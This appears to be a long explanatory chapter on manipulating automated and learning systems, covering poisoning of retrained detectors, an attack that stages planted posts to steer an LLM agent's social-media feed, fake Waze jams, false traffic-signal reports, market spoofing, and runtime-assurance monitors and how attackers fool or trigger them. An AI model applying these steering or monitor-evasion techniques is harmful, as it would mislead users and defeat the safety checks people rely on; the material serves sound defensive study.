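Operators typically retrain this detector every week, after removing anything that the previous week's version flagged. This creates a feedback loop, because the old model helps determine the new model's training data. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker adds a little chaff in the first week and more in each later week. Each poisoned model is more tolerant than the one before, so it lets through larger amounts of chaff that the original model would have flagged.

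Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, measured the effect on data from Abilene, a research network in the United States with 12 main sites. The detector missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. It missed 24% when the attacker had increased traffic on the chosen route by an average of 10% for a single week, and 50% when the traffic had grown by 5% a week for three weeks. That growth compounds to at most about 16%, which an operator could easily mistake for an ordinary increase. The attacker must control a router or customers' machines where the traffic enters the network.

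The same approach works on systems unrelated to floods. *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) found that anomaly detection offers limited protection against it in network coordinate systems, which computers use to estimate the delays between them.

*ANTIDOTE* also proposes a defence, which replaces the variance in PCA with a measure based on medians. The average of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is 22, but the median is 3 and would still be 3 if the 100 were a million. A few weeks of extreme values therefore have much less influence on what the detector learns. Rubinstein and colleagues report that the new detector resisted poisoning far better than ordinary PCA and performed about as well when there was no attack. Giving ordinary PCA more patterns to work with did not help.

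### The Like Trap

The detectors in these studies change because they retrain. *The Like Trap* (Xing, He and Li, September 2026) shows how an attacker can exploit a loop in which the model stays fixed and only a user's history changes. In the paper, a language model agent manages someone's social media account. It reads the feed and likes posts that suit its owner's profile. The attacker publishes a set of posts once and tries to get the recommender to fill the agent's feed with them.

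The recommender comes from OASIS, a program that simulates social media with AI agents as users. It turns the user's profile and every post into lists of numbers and measures how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. A post's score is

score = similarity to the user × (1 + average similarity to recent likes)

A planted post with a similarity of 0.70 to the user would normally rank below an ordinary post at 0.80. But if the agent has recently liked several other planted posts, the planted post might have an average similarity of 0.95 to the agent's recent likes, and the ordinary post only 0.60. The planted post then ranks higher, with a score of 0.70 × 1.95 = 1.365 against 0.80 × 1.60 = 1.28. If the agent likes it, similar posts gain a further advantage.

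To create this situation, Xing and colleagues plant posts in five stages. The first posts closely match the user's profile, so the recommender shows them without help from earlier likes. Each later stage is slightly less similar to the profile but still close to the stage before. For example, the similarity targets might be 0.87, 0.82, 0.78, 0.73 and 0.68. The attacker must know the user's public profile but doesn't need to know which language model runs the agent or how many posts the platform has.

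The planted posts can't drift indefinitely. Let s be the similarity of the last ordinary post that would make the recommender's shortlist. Suppose all the recent likes are final-stage posts, which are nearly identical to each other. A new post from that stage with similarity q to the user then scores about 2q. The ordinary post scores about s(1 + sq), because its similarity to the planted posts is roughly s × q. The planted post wins only if

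q ≥ s / (2 − s²)

If s is 0.80, the lower limit is about 0.59. Below that, the bonus from past likes can't make up for the post's poor match with the user. The limit also depends on how heavily the platform weights past likes. Cutting the like bonus to a fifth raises the limit to 0.75, and making the bonus five times as large lowers the limit to 0.29.

### What the simulated agents liked

Xing and colleagues tested the attack with 50 user profiles, 2,000 ordinary posts and 200 planted posts (40 for each stage). In each of 400 rounds, the recommender shortlisted the 100 highest-scoring posts and showed the agent ten of them, chosen at random. It based the like bonus on the agent's five most recent likes. The table gives averages per profile for six language models.

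| Agent's model | First round with five final-stage posts in the feed | Planted posts shortlisted despite low similarity to the user | Of these, liked by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 234 | 53 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 | 68 | 57 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 209 | 49 | 32 |
| DeepSeek v4 pro | 188 | 48 | 35 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 247 | 55 | 37 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 179 | 57 | 44 |

The third column counts planted posts whose similarity to the user was too low for the top 100. Between a quarter and a third of all the planted posts got in this way. The stages also appeared in the intended order, with the final one mainly after round 100. The timings are less precise than they look, because the paper gives the figure for GPT-5.4-nano as 209 in one place and 185 in others.

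The attack worked even when agents did not prefer the planted posts to ordinary ones. Xing and colleagues had written the planted posts in styles that language models tend to favour, such as using a stronger opening or a hint of expertise. Four of the models liked them more often than ordinary posts. GPT-5.4-nano and DeepSeek v4 pro liked both kinds at similar rates, yet the planted posts still spread through their feeds. For the attack to work, an agent only needs to like posts that match its owner's profile.

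The second half of the paper varies the attack and the recommender. Later stages appeared sooner when past likes had more weight, which is good evidence that the like bonus contributes to the effect. Remembering 10 or 20 likes instead of five slowed the later stages a little, because older likes favoured posts from earlier stages. An agent told to seek variety liked far fewer of the low-similarity posts, while one told to prefer posts like those it had already liked was easier to steer. The attack also worked with two other similarity measures and on four other collections of about 2,500 posts, although the tests on those collections used only 10 profiles and two models.

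The five stages mattered less than the theory suggests. When Xing and colleagues planted only final-stage posts, 40 of the 50 users still saw some of them, and adding earlier stages raised this to all 50. They had based the planted posts on real ones, so an agent that liked the originals was already giving the copies a bonus.

In a separate test, OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, managed the accounts using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its model. Planted posts again took up a large part of the feed. OpenClaw could only like a post, refresh the feed or do nothing, and it had no memory of earlier rounds, so the test covered much less than such an agent can normally do.

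Some features of the simulation make the takeover look stronger than it was. The ten posts are drawn at random from a shortlist of 100, so five from one stage can appear together by luck. With 20 final-stage posts on the shortlist, this would happen about once in 40 rounds. The first such round therefore doesn't mean that half the feed stays planted. Liked posts also leave the pool and are not replaced. GPT-5.4-nano liked roughly one post per round, so by the end it could have removed several hundred of the best matches, which would let weaker posts onto the shortlist even without a like bonus.

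Each simulation also contains only one agent. Xing and colleagues removed the effects of other users' reactions and of a post's age, both of which could bury a planted post that nobody else likes. Other users' reactions could also help the post if many agents with similar profiles liked the same posts. A large platform probably has many more posts that closely match any given user, which would raise s and leave the attacker less room. If s were 0.95, planted posts could fall only to about 0.87. X's ranking model doesn't multiply similarities this way, so the formula's exact limits don't apply there.

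### Tay and the "not spam" button

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous case of users corrupting a system that learns from them, but it is weaker evidence of poisoning than its reputation suggests. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it had posted racist and other abusive messages. Two days after the launch, Peter Lee, then head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a coordinated attack by some users who had exploited a vulnerability, but he did not explain what the vulnerability was.

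Many of Tay's worst messages were sentences that users had asked it to repeat. Repeating a sentence requires no learning and doesn't change what the chatbot tells the next person. Tay also produced some offensive replies without being asked to repeat anything. These may have come from what it learned that day, but Microsoft had built it partly from public conversations, and a model trained on those can produce offensive text without any attack. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same prompts to the version of Tay from before the launch and the version from the end of the day, and no such comparison appears to be public. The case does show that people will organise quickly to manipulate a public system, and that a system can seriously damage its owner's reputation before it has learned anything from users.

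False reports to mail filters are a clearer example of an attack on training data. Elie Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in 2018 that spammers had tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but the count doesn't show how far they shifted the filter.

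Suppose a simple filter scores a phrase by how often people mark messages containing it as spam. If people have marked 900 such messages as spam and 100 as legitimate, the phrase scores 90%. An attacker who adds 800 false "not spam" reports lowers the score to 900/1,800, or 50%, which may be low enough for the next spam campaign to reach people's inboxes.

Once spam reaches real inboxes, recipients report it and push the score back up, so the attack tends to die out. But few people look through their spam folders, so the attacker's accounts may supply most of the reports on messages the filter is still blocking. A modest number of false reports can then have a large effect.

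### Slowing the loop down

An operator can make an attack on a learning loop harder by delaying updates. Kloft and Laskov suggest storing new data, for example for 24 hours, and checking the false-alarm rate before the detector learns from it. Delay gives people time to notice and discard a burst of strange reports, but a detector can also spend a day raising false alarms after a website changes its design. Delay offers little protection against a boiling frog attack if each day's data looks acceptable compared with the previous day's.

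Comparing each new version with trusted reference data addresses this weakness, because the reference doesn't drift with the model. Bursztein recommended that developers keep a carefully checked set of examples that a new classifier must label correctly before release. The set must be large enough to reveal a small change. Kloft and Laskov's detector usually flagged 0.1% of normal requests, and they set the alarm limit at 0.5%. In a reference set of 500 normal requests, those rates would produce an average of 0.5 and 2.5 false alarms, a difference too small to measure reliably. The set also goes out of date, and refreshing it from live traffic gives the attacker a chance to contaminate it.

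Limiting each source's influence reduces v, the attacker's share of what the model learns from. In the spam example, if the 800 false reports came from 40 accounts and each account counted only once per phrase, the score would fall only to 900/1,040, or about 87%. The attacker can respond by opening more accounts, as with fake users in a recommender, so the limit works best when accounts are hard to create or new ones count for less. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people who report a lot of spam, and it may delay the filter's response to a new campaign that only a few people have received.

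If an attack gets through, the operator can roll the model back to an earlier version. This works only if the saved version predates the poisoning, so an operator who keeps two weeks of copies can't undo an attack that began three weeks ago. The operator must also remove the false data from the training records, or the next update will bring the problem back. In *The Like Trap*, the attack doesn't change the recommender's model, so the operator would instead delete the suspicious likes from the user's history. Either kind of rollback may also discard legitimate learning.

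All these defences make the system adapt more slowly, and some systems need to adapt quickly. Malware changes constantly, so a classifier that stops learning soon becomes unreliable. Developers use drift detectors, which are often learned models themselves, to notice when new data no longer resembles the training data. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) examines attacks on these detectors. An attacker who could hide drift might keep an outdated classifier in use without adding anything to its training data.

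## Setting off automatic responses on purpose

Many systems respond automatically to certain events, and an attacker can cause harm by faking an event to trigger the response. A map app reroutes drivers around a jam, a network defence blocks suspicious traffic, and a platform hides a post that many people have reported. Faking these events, unlike poisoning, does not require the attacker to change what the system has learned.

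The model may make no mistake when an attacker sets off an automatic response. This differs from the emergency braking set off by false depth readings, where the software misjudged the scene. In the notation of the first section, x̂ can be the most reasonable estimate from the data y, and the rule π can pick the action its designers intended for that estimate. Making the model more accurate therefore does little against a false trigger. The risk depends on how hard the trigger is to fake, how much harm the response does and who suffers it.

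### Traffic jams made of phones

Waze, a navigation app, estimates traffic speeds from the positions its users' phones report. In *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) tested how much false data it takes to make Waze show a traffic jam. They ran software that posed as phones in moving cars, usually between 3 and 5 am, on roads with no real Waze users for miles around.

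One slow fake car could make Waze report a traffic jam when no real users were nearby. Waze marked a highway with a 65 mph limit as congested when the car drove below 40 mph. The threshold was 20 mph on a local road with a 45 mph limit and 15 mph on a residential street with a 25 mph limit. A single fake car also created false jams on 18 other roads in the United States and Canada. The jam stayed on the map for 25 to 30 minutes if nobody else drove past. Waze reroutes drivers only if it estimates that the detour will be faster, so a false jam on a road with no good alternative appears on the map without diverting traffic.

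Real drivers at normal speed make the attack harder. By mixing slow and fast fake cars, Wang and colleagues inferred how Waze combined conflicting reports. If the larger group has N cars at speed M, the smaller group has n cars, and A is the average speed of all the cars, then

speed shown = (N × M + n × A) / (N + n)

Suppose ten real cars pass at 65 mph and the fake ones report 10 mph. With nine fake cars, a plain average would be 39 mph, just low enough to show a jam, but this formula gives 53 mph. With eleven fake cars, it gives 22 mph. The formula gives most of the control to whichever group is larger. An attacker could easily create the larger group, because one ordinary server could run 1,000 fake cars using 2% of its processor.

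The false accident reports on Waze also appeared on Google Maps, but the false jams did not. In February 2020 the German artist Simon Weckert created a jam on Google Maps with real phones, pulling 99 of them along the street in a handcart. According to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams on Google* (2020), each phone had its own SIM card and was using Maps for navigation, and the jam disappeared if the cart stopped. The Japan Media Arts Festival's award page for the work, *Google Maps Hacks*, describes a green street turning red and cars taking another route, but gives no count of the drivers affected. The phones reported their true positions and speeds, but Google Maps counted 99 slow phones as many slow cars.

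### The price of a sensitive trigger

Waze could require several slow cars before it reports a jam. This would make a false jam more expensive, but it would also delay the detection of real ones. If an average of λ users enter a road every ten minutes, independently of each other, the chance that at least k of them meet a real jam within ten minutes is

P = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λʲ / j!, summed over j = 0, 1, …, k − 1

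The table compares a quiet road, which averages two users every ten minutes, with a busy one, which averages 20. The user numbers are invented, but Wang and colleagues' experiments support the first figure in the last column.

| Slow cars required | Real jam detected, quiet road | Real jam detected, busy road | Fake cars needed when nobody else is there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | over 99% | 1 |
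| 3 | 32% | over 99% | 3 |
| 5 | 5% | over 99% | 5 |

On the quiet road, raising the requirement from one car to five makes the system miss nearly all the real jams, while the attacker needs just four more fake cars and can run a thousand on a server. On the busy road, the same change makes it miss almost none. A sensible threshold would therefore rise with the number of users a road normally has. Quiet roads would still be exposed, though a false jam there also misleads fewer people.

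The rule for removing a report involves the same trade-off. Wang and colleagues found that a false accident disappeared after two users in a row marked it as "not there". Requiring more users would keep false reports on the map for longer, but requiring only two presumably lets a pair of fake users remove a real accident.

### False queues at traffic signals

The US Department of Transportation sponsored I-SIG, a traffic-signal system that plans green lights using the positions and speeds that equipped vehicles broadcast. In tests at real intersections, it reduced total delay by 26.6%. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues studied what one vehicle could do to the system by broadcasting false data. Vehicles sign their messages, so the system can verify the sender, but it cannot verify the reported position.

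I-SIG uses search, not learning, to find the signal plan with the least total delay. By default, it plans two stages ahead. Each stage serves one of the two crossing roads, so each road gets one turn, and the planner tries to serve every vehicle in its data during that turn. If a false message reports a car that will arrive very late, the planner keeps the light green for it while real cars wait on the other road. In simulated traffic, the most damaging false message increased total delay by an average of 68.1%. Delay with I-SIG is normally 73.4% of what it would be without the system, so the attack would make delay about 23.4% higher than without I-SIG (0.734 × 1.681 ≈ 1.234).

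When the planner looked five stages ahead, it could leave the late car for the next turn, and the attack's increase in delay fell to 11.5%. The developers had chosen two stages because the roadside computer was too slow for more, and because the shorter plan seemed to do little harm, adding only 6.5% to the delay when there was no attack.

Looking further ahead stops helping when many cars lack the equipment. I-SIG then finds the farthest stopped vehicle that reports its position and assumes the lane in front of it holds one car every 6.56 metres. A single fake car stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore makes I-SIG estimate a queue of about 30 cars. Chen and colleagues simulated a real intersection, using traffic they counted from an hour of video, and attacked it at every planning cycle. The table shows the increase in total delay.

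| Planner | All cars equipped | 75% equipped | 50% equipped | 25% equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two stages | 66.7% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 46.2% |
| Five stages | 4.8% | 181.6% | 193.3% | 133.2% |

The five-stage planner did worse when only some vehicles were equipped because it could postpone the same real cars repeatedly. Left-turn queues outgrew their lanes and blocked traffic going straight. On one approach, 22% of the vehicles that arrived during the jam took more than seven minutes to make a trip that normally takes half a minute. The attacker had to know how the system was configured and predict its next plan. The test did not involve a real intersection. But Chen and colleagues cite an estimate that the partly equipped period could last 25 to 30 years, which makes it the more important case.

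Newer controllers learn when to change the lights. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) attacked a reinforcement-learning controller at a simulated junction in Cologne. The controller relied entirely on reported queue lengths and waiting times. The attacker could add up to 20 fake cars to each of two lanes on one approach.

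The average wait at the junction was about 5 seconds without an attack and about 10 seconds when the attacker added random numbers of cars to the reports. An attacker who trained an imitation of the traffic-light controller and used it to choose the false reports raised the wait to 15 or 16 seconds. Reporting the longest allowed queue every time raised it to about 17 seconds, as did an attack with full knowledge of the controller under the same limits. Knowledge of the model therefore gave almost no advantage in raising the average wait, although it matters a lot for a printed patch. The imitation did help the attacker choose whom to delay, since the attack could aim either to disrupt the junction or to get more green time.

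Saleh and colleagues identify the weakness as the reporting channel, whose data was not checked against any physical sensor. Their results don't show that learning made the junction more vulnerable. A long queue is supposed to get a green light, and a hand-written rule that serves the longest queue would presumably be easy to exploit in the same way.

### False news and false orders in markets

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US share prices fell by about 1% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly once the report was denied.

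The case is good evidence that a false report can briefly move a market, but only weak evidence that the report fooled a machine learning model. Many commentators blamed trading programs that read the news, and the speed of the fall is consistent with that. However, traders also read Twitter and can sell within seconds of seeing a headline, and a program that never reads news may sell because prices are already falling. Separating these explanations would require records of who sold and what prompted each sale, and no such breakdown appears to be public.

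Traders can also create false triggers by placing orders. In spoofing, a trader places buy or sell orders to fake demand or supply, often intending to cancel them before anyone accepts. The exchange's order book, its public list of offers, is accurate because the orders exist, but the trader is misrepresenting their intentions. The United States banned spoofing in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, tested whether such orders could mislead learned models. Each model read one minute of order-book data and predicted whether a share's price would rise, fall or stay about the same ten seconds later. An attacker with full knowledge of the model and of the minute's trading could reduce one neural network's accuracy on Ford shares from 36.6% to about 7%. The attacker's orders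 were worth about $24,000 on average, while random orders with a budget of over $2 million reduced accuracy by only 3.4 points.

No real trader knows the next minute's trading, so Goldblum and colleagues also prepared a fixed pattern of orders in advance, equal to about 0.8% of the shares on the book. The pattern switched 36.1% of the network's eligible correct predictions to the answer the attacker wanted. The figure was 40.5% for a different type of network, which the attacker had not used to design the pattern, but only 11.9% for a simple linear model. Some of the attacks resembled spoofing, although nobody had programmed them to.

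The models were barely more accurate than chance (33.3%), so the attacker was mostly disrupting weak predictions. The test also replayed historical data, so other traders could not react to the false orders. Goldblum and colleagues attacked only the price prediction, and a real trading system would apply further rules before buying or selling. They show that a learned model can respond to orders that nobody means to fill, but not that an attacker could profit from this.

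The "flash crash" of May 2010 is an example of instability in automated trading. US regulators traced it largely to a program that sold faster as trading volume rose, whatever the price. A British trader later admitted spoofing in the same market, but how much his orders contributed to the crash remains disputed. The selling program followed a simple rule, so the crash does not show how learned models behave.

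### Turning a defence against the people it protects

Some network defences look for traffic that behaves like a new computer worm, extract a piece of text that the suspicious messages share, and block everything that contains it. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) describes how an attacker can make such a defence block legitimate requests. The attacker imitates a worm while sending text that also occurs in ordinary requests, such as part of a popular page's address, and the defence then blocks everyone who asks for that page. The defence's analysis is correct in a narrow sense, since the suspicious messages do share that text.

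One defense is to check each new blocking rule against a collection of normal traffic and discard any rule that would block it. In later work, Chung and Mok argue that this fails because of characteristics that real traffic commonly has, and present two attacks that get past it. For example, if a website changes every day, a collection recorded last week contains no requests for a page that the site will publish tomorrow, so a rule that blocks that page would pass the check.

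False reports to a moderation system work in much the same way. If a platform hides any post that receives 20 reports until a moderator has reviewed it, anyone with 20 accounts can hide a post for as long as the review takes. If the post announces a demonstration, the moderator may restore it too late for anyone to attend. In December 2021 Meta, which owns Facebook, said it had removed a network in Vietnam that had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government. The number of complaints doesn't show how many accounts the platform suspended because of them. Raising the threshold would protect those critics better, but dangerous posts would stay up longer.

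Attackers can also make an innocent person look guilty. Digiday's *WTF is viewbotting?* explains that some people send automated viewers to another person's livestream, hoping to harm the streamer. Fake plays earned Michael Smith royalties, but these fake viewers could get the channel's owner banned for breaking the platform's rules. A detector that flags the viewers as bots is correct, but it would be a mistake to assume that the owner ordered them.

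Twitch, a livestreaming service, has introduced a milder penalty than a ban. For a fixed period, it limits a channel's displayed audience to a level based on its past genuine viewers, and repeat offenders get longer limits. A rival who sends bots to trigger the limit gains less than from a ban. But if a channel that normally has 50 viewers attracted 200 real ones after a mention elsewhere, a limit near 50 would hide that growth, and Digiday notes that Twitch favours channels with many viewers on its home page. Repeated attacks could also extend the penalty. Twitch's chief executive says detection must be precise so that legitimate viewers count, but even perfect detection of bots wouldn't identify who sent them.

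### Cones and fifty taxis

In July 2023 a San Francisco group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to put traffic cones on the bonnets of empty robotaxis. The cars stopped and did not move until someone removed the cone. Stopping is a sensible response to an unexpected object on the bonnet. Fortune (2023) reports that the group accused the robotaxi companies Waymo and Cruise of blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and that the protest took place while a state regulator was considering whether to let both companies expand.

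Two years later, in July 2025, 50 people gathered at dusk on a dead-end street in San Francisco and each ordered a Waymo at the same time, but nobody got in. Riley Walz, a software engineer, organised the event and publicised it that October, according to Bedigan (2025), in *Road to nowhere*. Carscoops reports that, by Walz's account, each car waited about ten minutes before leaving, and Waymo eventually stopped all rides within two blocks until the morning. Each person paid a $5 no-show fee, as SFist (2025) also reports. The group therefore spent about $250 to occupy cars for a total of roughly eight hours and close a small area to other customers overnight.

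Walz called it a "DDOS", short for distributed denial of service. He also said that Waymo had handled it well and that it was probably not much different from the end of a big concert. The concert comparison is fair for the dispatch software. Fifty real people with valid accounts requested cars on one street, and the software had no obvious way to detect that they didn't want to travel.

Hong (2026), in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered onto the same street*, uses the event to discuss whether robotaxis need stronger cybersecurity rules. An executive at QNX, which makes software for vehicles, compares such protection to airbags, which took decades to become compulsory. Rules against intrusion are worth having, but they would not have prevented this event, because nobody broke into anything. Limiting simultaneous bookings for one street might have prevented it, but would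 also worsen service when demand is real, such as after a concert.

The difference between a protest, a prank and an attack lies mostly in purpose, openness and the choice of victim. Safe Street Rebel gave its reasons publicly, targeted the companies it was criticising and told people to make sure the car was empty. Walz's group apparently wanted to amuse people and see what would happen, and it left some strangers unable to get a ride. Someone who used a cone to trap a passenger, or fifty bookings to block a fire station, would be carrying out an attack. These distinctions matter for how the law and the public should treat the people involved, but they are much less useful to a designer, because the car detects the same cone in each case. A protest can also do unintended harm if the stationary car blocks an ambulance.

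### Checking that a crowd is really there

When a system acts on reports from a crowd of users, its operator can make fake users harder to create. Requiring a phone number helps a little, but attackers can rent numbers. Wang and colleagues instead propose checking whether phones are physically near each other. When two Waze users appear to be close together, the server has one phone broadcast a random code over Wi-Fi and the other report the code back, which software faking its location can't receive.

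This worked between two cars on a highway at about 65 mph. The second phone received the code 98% of the time when the cars were less than 80 metres apart, and less than 10% of the time beyond 140 metres. Each successful transfer links the two phones in a network. Fake phones can link freely to each other, but they can link to real users' phones only through a physical phone that the attacker drives around. An algorithm spreads trust along the links, starting from a few known places such as public Wi-Fi in cafés, and little of it reaches the fakes.

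Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 real users and 1,000 fake ones. When the attacker had a single physical phone, the algorithm ranked a randomly chosen fake user as less trustworthy than a randomly chosen real one more than 98% of the time. To reduce this to 50%, no better than guessing, the attacker needed at least 500 physical phones. Keeping 3,000 fake users reasonably well hidden took 60,000 links to real users, or 20 for each fake. Even a sensitive trigger, such as one that requires only five slow cars, therefore becomes a real obstacle when each fake car takes hours of driving.

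The simulation used a synthetic network, so the numbers could be quite different in a real city. Wang and colleagues also marked the lowest-ranked 10% of users as fake, or 1,100 of 11,000, so even a perfect ranking would have flagged 100 real people. Honest drivers who rarely pass another Waze user could also be flagged because they would have few links, and their reports matter most on quiet roads.

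Proof of physical presence would not have stopped Weckert, who had 99 real phones, or Walz, who had 50 real people. A map could count phones that stay within a metre of each other as one vehicle, which would detect the handcart and correct the count for a full bus. It could also compare the phones with sensors that the crowd doesn't control. Chen and colleagues suggest this for traffic signals, using the vehicle detectors that many cities have buried at the stop line. If a detector registers no cars for several minutes, that is strong evidence against a reported queue of 30.

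The operator still has to decide what to do with conflicting reports. Wang and colleagues point out that if a map ignored every inconsistent report, attackers would have another automatic response to set off, since they could switch off traffic information for a road by sending reports that contradict the real ones.

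## Limiting the harm a manipulated output can do

Every defence described so far, from sensor fusion and cumulative-sum detection to limits on each account's influence, lets some attacks through. A designer can therefore assume that some manipulated inputs will fool the model, and decide in advance what the rest of the system may do with its output. In the notation of the first section, this means restricting the action u regardless of the estimate x̂. CaMeL's separation of instructions from data partly does this, because it blocks some tool calls even when planted text has fooled a model.

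### A simple check on a complex controller

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him three times to recover. At the third order, a program called Auto GCAS took over, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

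*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this rescue to introduce runtime assurance. The main controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes an action. A monitor checks the action and lets it through unchanged if it would keep the system within safe limits. Otherwise, a simpler backup controller replaces or modifies it. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha.

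Engineers can verify the monitor and the backup even if they can't verify the main controller. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this verification doesn't get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it whenever the controller changes.

The monitor has to act before the system breaks a rule. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can save it. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, a simple safe limit is

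gap ≥ v²/2b + vτ

where v is the speed, b is the braking deceleration and τ is the delay before the brakes act. At 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), with b = 6 metres per second squared and τ = 0.2 seconds, the car needs 18.75 + 3 = 21.75 metres. When the gap shrinks to that distance, the monitor must apply the brakes, even if the neural network proposes to accelerate.

A monitor prevents only the harm that its rule describes. One that stops a car from hitting the vehicle ahead would not detect a missed stop sign. It would also do nothing against JackZebra, an attack that leads a car to the wrong destination while the car drives more or less normally.

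The backup doesn't always need verification in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that checks made while the system runs can replace that verification. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands. Such proofs apply to a mathematical model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid if the real system deviates significantly from its model.

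The same arrangement can restrict software agents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) places a gate between an agent that proposes changes to cloud infrastructure and the system that carries them out. But there is no formula for whether a change is sensible, as there is for braking distance, so the gate's assessment remains probabilistic. A fixed rule, such as never deleting the only backup, is easier to verify but covers fewer mistakes.

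### What the monitor must be able to trust

The braking rule depends on accurate measurements of gap and speed. Suppose stripes on the obstacle make a stereo camera overestimate its distance by 10 metres, and the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor applies the brakes when the reported gap is 21.75 metres, but the true gap is 11.75 metres. The car travels 3 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 8.75 metres for braking, so it hits the obstacle at about 11 metres per second (24 mph) even though the monitor's software worked exactly as its designers had proved it would.

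Designers can add an allowance ε for errors in the measured distance:

gap ≥ v²/2b + vτ + ε

The guarantee then holds against any attacker who can't produce an error larger than ε. However, Bhupathiraju and colleagues made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away on one commercial camera. Allowing for an error that large would nearly double the required gap, to about 42 metres, which is impractical in city traffic. It makes more sense to give the monitor a sensor that the attack doesn't affect, such as radar.

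*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that protects the monitor by isolating it from the neural network. The network runs under an ordinary operating system such as Linux, while sensing, the monitor, the backup controller and the commands to the motors run in a separate protected area of the same chip. An attacker who breaks into the Linux side therefore can't simply switch off the monitor. In tests on an inverted pendulum and a small rover, the backup controller prevented faults caused by the neural network. Isolation doesn't help if the false reading comes through the sensor itself, so an attacker who can also falsify the monitor's sensor readings would be a harder test.

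The monitor needs to check how old each reading is. McGraw and colleagues note that an attacker can easily control network lag. At 15 metres per second, a car moves 1.5 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. A monitor can treat a late reading as a failed check. In the design by Nesti and colleagues, the backup can also take over when the neural network misses its deadline, which would offer some protection against attacks like SlowTrack that slow perception down.

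Identical monitors, like identical cameras, tend to fail together. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern about simultaneous failures is a software fault that every copy shares. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore favours combining different algorithms or different kinds of sensor.

### When the attacker wants the fallback

A fallback is also an automatic response, so an attacker may try to trigger it, as the protesters did when they put cones on robotaxis. A false trigger that makes a car stop suddenly is especially dangerous on a motorway. No single fallback is safe everywhere. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't stop.

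A milder fallback reduces the harm an attacker can do by triggering it. If sensors disagree, a car could slow down instead of stopping. At 7.5 metres per second, the braking rule requires a gap of 6.2 metres, or 16.2 with a 10-metre allowance for false readings. Even the larger gap is shorter than the 21.75 metres the car needs at 15 metres per second with no allowance. Slowing down therefore protects against a false distance reading, and a false alarm delays passengers without blocking the road. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the general idea as limiting the learned controller's authority to times when the assumptions behind its safety hold.

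The fallback may also be easier to manipulate than normal operation. Suppose a car relies more on satellite navigation when confidence in its lidar locator drops. An attacker could disrupt the lidar to trigger the change and then spoof the satellite signal. A designer should therefore assess the fallback as a separate target, with its own inputs and weaknesses.

Nesti and colleagues warn that frequently switching between two controllers can make a system unstable if the designer doesn't handle it properly. One remedy is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching to the backup controller and switching back. For example, the backup might take over at a gap of 22 metres and return control only at 30. This prevents rapid switching but makes each false trigger last longer.

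Operators may respond to repeated false triggers by loosening the monitor's limits or turning it off. *Synergistic Simplex* describes an earlier design, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary fallbacks by passing limited information from the safe controller to the complex one. The paper's own design allows richer cooperation between the two sides. Information that flows to the safe side needs careful checking because it could carry the effects of an attack.

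### Limits on how much the system can do

When the harm comes from many small mistakes, a system can limit the number of actions instead of checking each one more closely. Suppose a company uses a model to approve refunds, and each wrong approval costs $40. An attacker finds a kind of false claim that the model accepts. If the system approves 5,000 of these an hour for six hours before anyone notices, the company loses $1.2 million. A limit of 200 approvals an hour would cap the loss at $48,000 over the same six hours.

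In general, with a loss of L per wrong action, a cap of c actions an hour and T hours before detection,

maximum loss = L × c × T

so halving the time to detection is worth as much as halving the cap. The cap also delays honest customers whenever they make more claims than it allows. The table assumes that 1,000 honest claims an hour arrive for six hours after a big sale.

| Approvals allowed per hour | Maximum loss in a six-hour attack | Honest claims waiting after a six-hour rush |
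|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $1,200,000 | 0 |
| 1,000 | $240,000 | 0 |
| 500 | $120,000 | 3,000 |
| 200 | $48,000 | 4,800 |

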